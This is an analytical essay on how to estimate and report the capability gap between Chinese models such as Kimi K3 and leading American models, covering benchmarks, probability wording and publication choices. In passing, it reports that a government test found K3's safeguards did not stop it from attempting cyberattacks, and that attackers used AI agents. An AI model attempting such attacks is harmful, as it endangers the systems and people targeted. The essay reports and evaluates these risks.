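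These statements are weak evidence of restraint. Trump gave no details. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements. The announcements included no way for either side to check whether the other had paused. Still, the talks make it harder to treat Chinese refusal as a known fact. In the race models, the belief that the other side will refuse can be enough to keep both countries racing.

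### Open models after K3

There was better evidence for worrying about K3's weights than for thinking the American lead was gone. Moonshot's technical announcement covered benchmarks at length but barely mentioned risks, and early users reported that the model had no safeguards against misuse in biology.

No government published a test of K3's biological capabilities comparable to the one on hacking. K3 beat Opus and GPT-5.5 on GeneBench-Pro, OpenAI's test of judgement in computational biology, which no earlier open model had come close to doing. This result is a reason to test whether K3 can help with biological weapons, but it doesn't show that it can, because the benchmark measures research skill.

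In July Mowshowitz expected a modest rise in ordinary kinds of trouble and put the chance that the release would prove a serious mistake at about 2%. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The centre found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

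K3's weights had been public since late July, so it could have contributed to the rise, but the timing is not evidence that it did. Attackers could also use GLM-5.2, Alibaba's models and others, and those who buy resold access don't need an open model. Investigators would have to identify the model used in particular attacks to connect the rise to K3. The warning supports the broader concern that a model months behind the frontier can still help attackers.

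Moonshot followed K3 with K3.1 Pro. On 1 December Amazon released Ergo, a model with downloadable weights, and promoted it as an American alternative to Chinese models. K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*. On Amazon's own coding test, Ergo passed 65% of tasks, while Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85%. Because the best American models could not be downloaded, an American business that wanted to run a strong coding model on its own machines still had reason to choose a Chinese one.

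## How to report a capability gap without misleading

On 4 December 2026, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* reported that Moonshot's newest model had taken 93 days to reach a level previously associated with a closed American model. Below the headline, the article added that K3.1 Pro trailed the best closed models by 11 to 12 points on a different index. Both figures may be right, since the first compares K3.1 Pro with one American model and the second compares it with the best closed models. But someone who reads only the headline will probably conclude that China is three months behind.

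Analysts can prevent much of this confusion, although each way of doing so has a cost.

### Before the release

Analysts who write down what they expect from a rival's next release beforehand can check afterwards whether it was a surprise. K3 was in line with the existing trend for Chinese models, but few people who read the headlines on 17 July had ever seen that trend plotted.

A useful forecast includes a test, a date and a range. In July, Mowshowitz expected an open model to match Anthropic's Mythos by the end of the year unless the Chinese government intervened. His forecast has a date but no test, so people could disagree then about whether it had come true.

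*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) shows the benefit of being specific. In January, Cotra's median forecast was that by the end of 2026 the best model would succeed half the time on software tasks that take an expert 24 hours. Her 20th and 80th percentiles were about 15 and 40 hours. A new model then reached about 12 hours, up from five, and in early March she wrote that her forecast was much too conservative. Because the forecast was on record, she could correct it ten months before the end of the year.

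The main drawback of publishing a forecast is the risk of embarrassment, which may matter more to a government agency than to a blogger. Forecasting also used to be expensive. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), a team of top human forecasters would take weeks and charge thousands of dollars, but AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on standard questions. Researchers still have to find out how well that success carries over to less standard questions, which may include what a secretive company will release next.

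Evaluators can also commit to a method in advance. Before K3's weights were public, UK AISI announced that it would test the model on the same basis as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. This makes it harder to choose tests that suit a preferred answer, but tests designed for older models may miss what is new about the next one.

### Which gap, and behind whom?

Two tests of K3 gave opposite impressions within days of each other. Artificial Analysis ran it on AA-Briefcase, a private test of office work such as preparing spreadsheets and presentations. K3 scored 1,543 on an Elo scale, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 1,501 and just behind Fable 5 at 1,574. If the scale works like chess Elo, Fable 5 would beat K3 in only about 54% of direct comparisons. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) then reported that K3 had scored 32.2% on the British and American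 governments' hacking test, while the top American models averaged 76.2%.

A report should name the ability in the same sentence as the gap. Shen's headline did so, and The Decoder followed "Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin" with "on cyber exploits". But a reader with one decision to make may then be left with six gaps and no overall answer. A report can avoid most of this problem by giving the overall figure first, then the gap in the ability that matters most to the reader.

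The comparison also needs to name the models involved. Shen noted that the top American models in the hacking test were unnamed, so readers could not tell whether K3 trailed public models or models open only to selected users. Reporting one figure for the best public model and another for the best model known to exist would make this clear. But a company could then announce an unreleased model just to look further ahead. Analysts can limit this by counting an unreleased model only if an outside evaluator has tested it, as CAISI did with Mythos Preview.

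Months are a poor unit for a capability gap when the pace of progress changes. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) cites METR's estimate that Anthropic is now progressing about twice as fast as it historically did, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The gap is easier to understand when a report names a task that the leader can do and the follower cannot, such as taking full control of a browser.

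Held-out benchmarks, whose questions stay private, are still worth using, although outsiders have to trust whoever wrote them. They do not always favour the leader. K3, for example, came second on AA-Briefcase.

### Updating an estimate, with numbers

Suppose, for illustration, that before a release an analyst thinks the gap is 7 months, with a standard deviation of 2 months. This means there is roughly a two-in-three chance that the gap is between 5 and 9 months. First-week benchmarks then suggest a gap of 3 months, with a standard deviation of 3 months because the tests are few and hurried.

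If the errors in the two estimates are independent and follow a bell curve, Bayes' rule gives a weighted average. Each estimate counts in proportion to 1 divided by the square of its standard deviation:

weight of the earlier estimate = 1/2² = 0.25

weight of the first-week estimate = 1/3² ≈ 0.111

updated gap = (0.25 × 7 + 0.111 × 3) / (0.25 + 0.111) ≈ 5.8 months

The news suggested a gap four months smaller, but the analyst's estimate should fall by only about 1.2 months.

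Now suppose that early benchmarks are known to flatter newcomers by 2 months. The analyst corrects the first-week figure from 3 to 5 before averaging:

updated gap = (0.25 × 7 + 0.111 × 5) / (0.25 + 0.111) ≈ 6.4 months

The new standard deviation is 1/√0.361, or about 1.7 months, so the gap is probably between 4.7 and 8 months. Reporting three months is therefore an overreaction, though insisting on exactly seven ignores evidence.

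The two-month correction has to come from a record of how first-week estimates of earlier models compared with later, more careful ones. Without that record, an analyst could choose whatever correction gave the answer they wanted.

The same arithmetic can change the estimate a lot when the new evidence is good. If careful private tests a month later give a gap of 4 months with a standard deviation of 1 month, the estimate falls from 6.4 months to about 4.6. This holds only if the new tests are largely independent of the old ones, because an analyst who counts the same benchmarks twice will become too certain.

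### Probability and confidence

A range can be too wide to be useful. Cotra reports that the 95% confidence interval around the 12-hour measurement ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model's abilities had nearly exceeded what the test could measure. Decision makers may also reduce a range to its midpoint. Before the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, the CIA's deputy director put the chance that bin Laden was in the house at 60% and other analysts put it at 40%, according to KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014). President Obama later called it "a 55-45 situation". His figure was a fair average, but it left out the reasons the estimates differed.

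Words alone are usually less clear than numbers. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent recalls a 1951 intelligence estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When a State Department official asked what odds he had meant, Kent said 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

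He proposed a short list of terms with fixed odds. Some colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought such precision bogus, and the list never became official. American intelligence agencies now have a similar scale in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive also known as ICD 203:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
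| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

The same words can still mean different things on different scales. Kent used "almost certain" for anything from 87% to 99%, so a 90% chance would be "almost certain" on his scale but "very likely" under the directive.

The directive also separates likelihood, the chance that something is true or will happen, from confidence, which describes how good the basis for that judgement is. An analyst may reach the same estimate, such as a 70% chance that a rival is at least four months behind, from a year of testing or from one afternoon with a chatbot. The estimate based on one afternoon is much more likely to change with the next piece of evidence. Under the directive, analysts may not combine a confidence level and a likelihood in one sentence, because readers confuse them.

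Official reports have often failed to explain analysts' confidence in their findings. Research from the National Intelligence University cites the 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes as an example. After the September 2001 attacks and the failure of that estimate, Congress required reviews of whether analysts expressed uncertainty properly.

A scale helps only if readers can see it. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) showed 924 people statements from American intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers had meant. They then measured how far each answer overlapped with the official range. If a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together, an overlap of 53%.

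Average overlap was 32% for words alone and 66% when the numbers followed in brackets. Putting the scale behind a link or in a pop-up made little difference. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* describes a separate experiment in which 1,202 people also understood numerical ranges, with or without accompanying words, better than words alone.

The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* summarises studies in which readers took high probabilities to be lower than the writers meant and low ones to be higher. A reader told that China is "very unlikely" to have caught up may therefore think this more likely than the analyst does.

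Numbers also preserve information that verbal terms lose. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) analyzed 888,328 geopolitical forecasts and found that rounding them as coarsely as the usual verbal terms do made them less accurate.

### Does the wording change decisions?

In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) asked American national security officials to judge hypothetical proposals, such as a hostage rescue. Some officials read that the hostages were "likely" to be at the suspected location, while others read that the chance was 65%. Critics of numerical estimates had feared that a precise figure would look more scientific than it was and encourage rash action.

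The opposite happened in one group of 199 officials. Those who saw numbers supported the rescue less (4.52 versus 5.33 on a seven-point scale) and were more willing to wait for further information (4.11 versus 3.14). Numbers also reduced support among 1,458 members of the public, but they made almost no difference to overall support in a second group of 208 officials, who judged three kinds of proposal.

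In the experiment, using numbers made participants more overconfident when they had to give their own probabilities, especially the least accurate participants. Training may help. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, studied 1,894 officials and found that two minutes of training significantly improved their judgements.

None of this research was about AI or followed a real decision. It suggests that a number in a report about a Chinese model could make an official more willing to wait for better evidence, but nobody has shown that it would. Waiting can also be a mistake, because a government that waits for certainty about a dangerous model may lose time it needs to protect hospitals and power stations.

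### Rewriting a headline

Axios' headline of 17 July, "China just erased America's AI lead", gives no range, ability or degree of certainty. With the evidence available that weekend, a calibrated version might have read:

> Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came first in a vote on web page design but is likely (55–80%) four to eight months behind the best American models overall, including those closed to the public. Confidence in this estimate is low because few outsiders have been able to use K3. Independent tests on long, private tasks could change the estimate.

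| Original | Calibrated version | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| "China" | Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI | One company released one model |
| "just" | Left out | K3 was on a trend that had lasted for years |
| "erased" | Four to eight months behind | A range replaces the claim that the gap is zero |
| "America's" | The best American models, including those closed to the public | Readers learn what K3 is compared with |
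| "AI lead" | First in web page design, behind overall | The vote measured only one ability |
| No probability | Likely (55–80%) | Some informed people thought K3 was only weeks behind |
| No confidence level | Low, in its own sentence | Readers can expect the estimate to change |
| No possible correction | Tests on long, private tasks | Readers know what to look for next |

The range reflects estimates by Mowshowitz and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. The probability is a judgement that allows for smaller or larger gaps. Someone else might reasonably choose slightly different numbers.

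Three sentences are too long for a headline. "China's Kimi K3 wins web design vote but trails top US models by months" would fit, with the rest in the first paragraph. It would attract fewer readers than a misleading one, and news outlets' wish to avoid that loss probably explains more bad headlines than ignorance does.

The last sentence of the calibrated version follows another rule in the directive, that analysts should name signs that would change their judgement. They must also explain how a new judgement differs from an earlier one. In AI, the second requirement would mean that anyone who reports a smaller gap has to explain whether the rival improved, the tests changed or the earlier estimate was wrong.

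### When calm is the mistake

Giving weight to the existing trend usually makes an analyst calmer about a new release, but calm forecasts of AI progress have recently been inaccurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, were furthest off, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still predicted slower progress than occurred, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

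Some forecasts greatly underestimated AI progress. Todd expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven in September 2026.

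These forecasts were about the pace of AI, not the gap between two rivals. Suppose an analyst expects the leader to reach a dangerous level of hacking ability in month 24 and the follower in month 30. Progress is faster than expected, and the leader gets there in month 12 and the follower in month 18. The analyst was right about the six-month gap but wrong by a year about when the follower would become dangerous.

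Todd's review therefore doesn't show that people underestimated China relative to America. Some of the largest surprises came from leading American companies. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

People who underestimate the pace of AI progress can overreact to a rival if they credit it with advances that the whole industry has made. Some users of DeepSeek's free app may have done this.

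Forecasters have also overestimated the pace of AI progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario of very rapid AI progress and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they predicted, an estimate they later revised to about 75%. A general rule of making every forecast more alarming would have made theirs less accurate.

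The objection identifies a weakness in the worked example. If a rival leaps ahead, an analyst who trusts the trend will at first be badly wrong. The remedy is to assign some probability to a break in the trend. Suppose an analyst gives it 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, and a careful test then produces a result 40 times as likely if the trend has broken as if it has held. The odds become 40 to 19, a probability of about 68%. If the analyst had started at 0%, no evidence could have raised the probability.

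Officials need to know when a rival will reach a dangerous level of capability, as well as how far it trails. A six-month gap may be a good reason for an American company to keep its safety tests, but it doesn't justify a hospital delaying its security updates.

### When the true gap is small

Even accurate reporting could do harm if the race is close. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* concludes that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when small leads are likely to decide the winner. Nobody knows whether AI is such a race, so an evaluator who finds a three-week gap can't be sure that publishing it is safe.

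Publishing all evaluation results lets outsiders find mistakes and gives defenders the same warning as attackers. Secrecy protects little when a model is open-weight, because rival companies can download it and measure it themselves. Official silence would leave the public with rumours, while the companies that might cut their testing would already have the facts. The case for withholding results is stronger when an evaluator has private access to an unreleased model and finds that it is close to a competitor's in capability.

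The evaluator could tell governments first, giving them time to warn hospitals or repair software before criminals learned what the model could do. But officials can overreact too, and those who want to speed up their own country's developers might leak only the alarming part. A short, fixed delay before guaranteed publication limits both the secrecy and the opportunity for selective leaks.

A third possibility is to publish safety findings alongside the gap. The government did this when it tested K3, reporting that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks. Readers could see that K3's developer had nearly reached the frontier without solving a problem that American companies were spending money on.

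OpenAI's rules allow it to change its own safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, so it could use a report of a reckless competitor as part of its justification. Evaluators can make this misuse harder by stating exactly which dangerous ability they tested and whether the rival's model reached the level described in the rules.

On balance, evaluators should publish the gap and the safety findings together, and give governments a brief head start only on specific dangers they can act on. They should never adjust the reported gap to reduce competitive pressure. An exaggerated lead can be dangerous if the leader believes it. Once people discover the adjustment, they will also have less reason to believe the next reassuring estimate, even if it is true.

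### Speed and independence

An evaluator that takes two months may be too late. The threat of sanctions came within five days of K3's release. UK AISI and CAISI published their results after a week, but could run only a few tests. ODNI's directive makes timeliness one of its five main standards, because analysis that arrives after a decision cannot improve that decision.

Evaluators can publish in stages. On release day, they can restate what they had expected and list what nobody yet knows. Within a week, they can publish a first estimate with a wide range and a date for the full results. When they publish the full results, they can explain what changed and why.

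Journalists may drop the word "preliminary", and readers may remember only the first number. If the first estimate is too weak to change the earlier one much, an evaluator may do better to publish only the test scores and wait before converting them into a gap in months.

Independence matters most in that first week, when nobody else has results to compare. The directive bars intelligence analysts from shaping their judgements to support a policy. Analysts who think politics has influenced their work can complain confidentially to an official called an ombuds. These rules don't apply to CAISI, which belongs to the Commerce Department, but it could adopt similar ones. They would offer limited protection, since even the intelligence ombuds reports to a senior official of the same office.

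A joint test by two governments makes it harder for either to suppress a result. But Britain and the United States are allies, and both may prefer to find that Chinese models are behind. Private evaluators that need early access to a company's models have a reason not to offend it. Any report of a gap should therefore name who paid for the test, chose the tasks and provided access to the models. This helps other researchers decide which results to repeat first, though it won't remove any bias.
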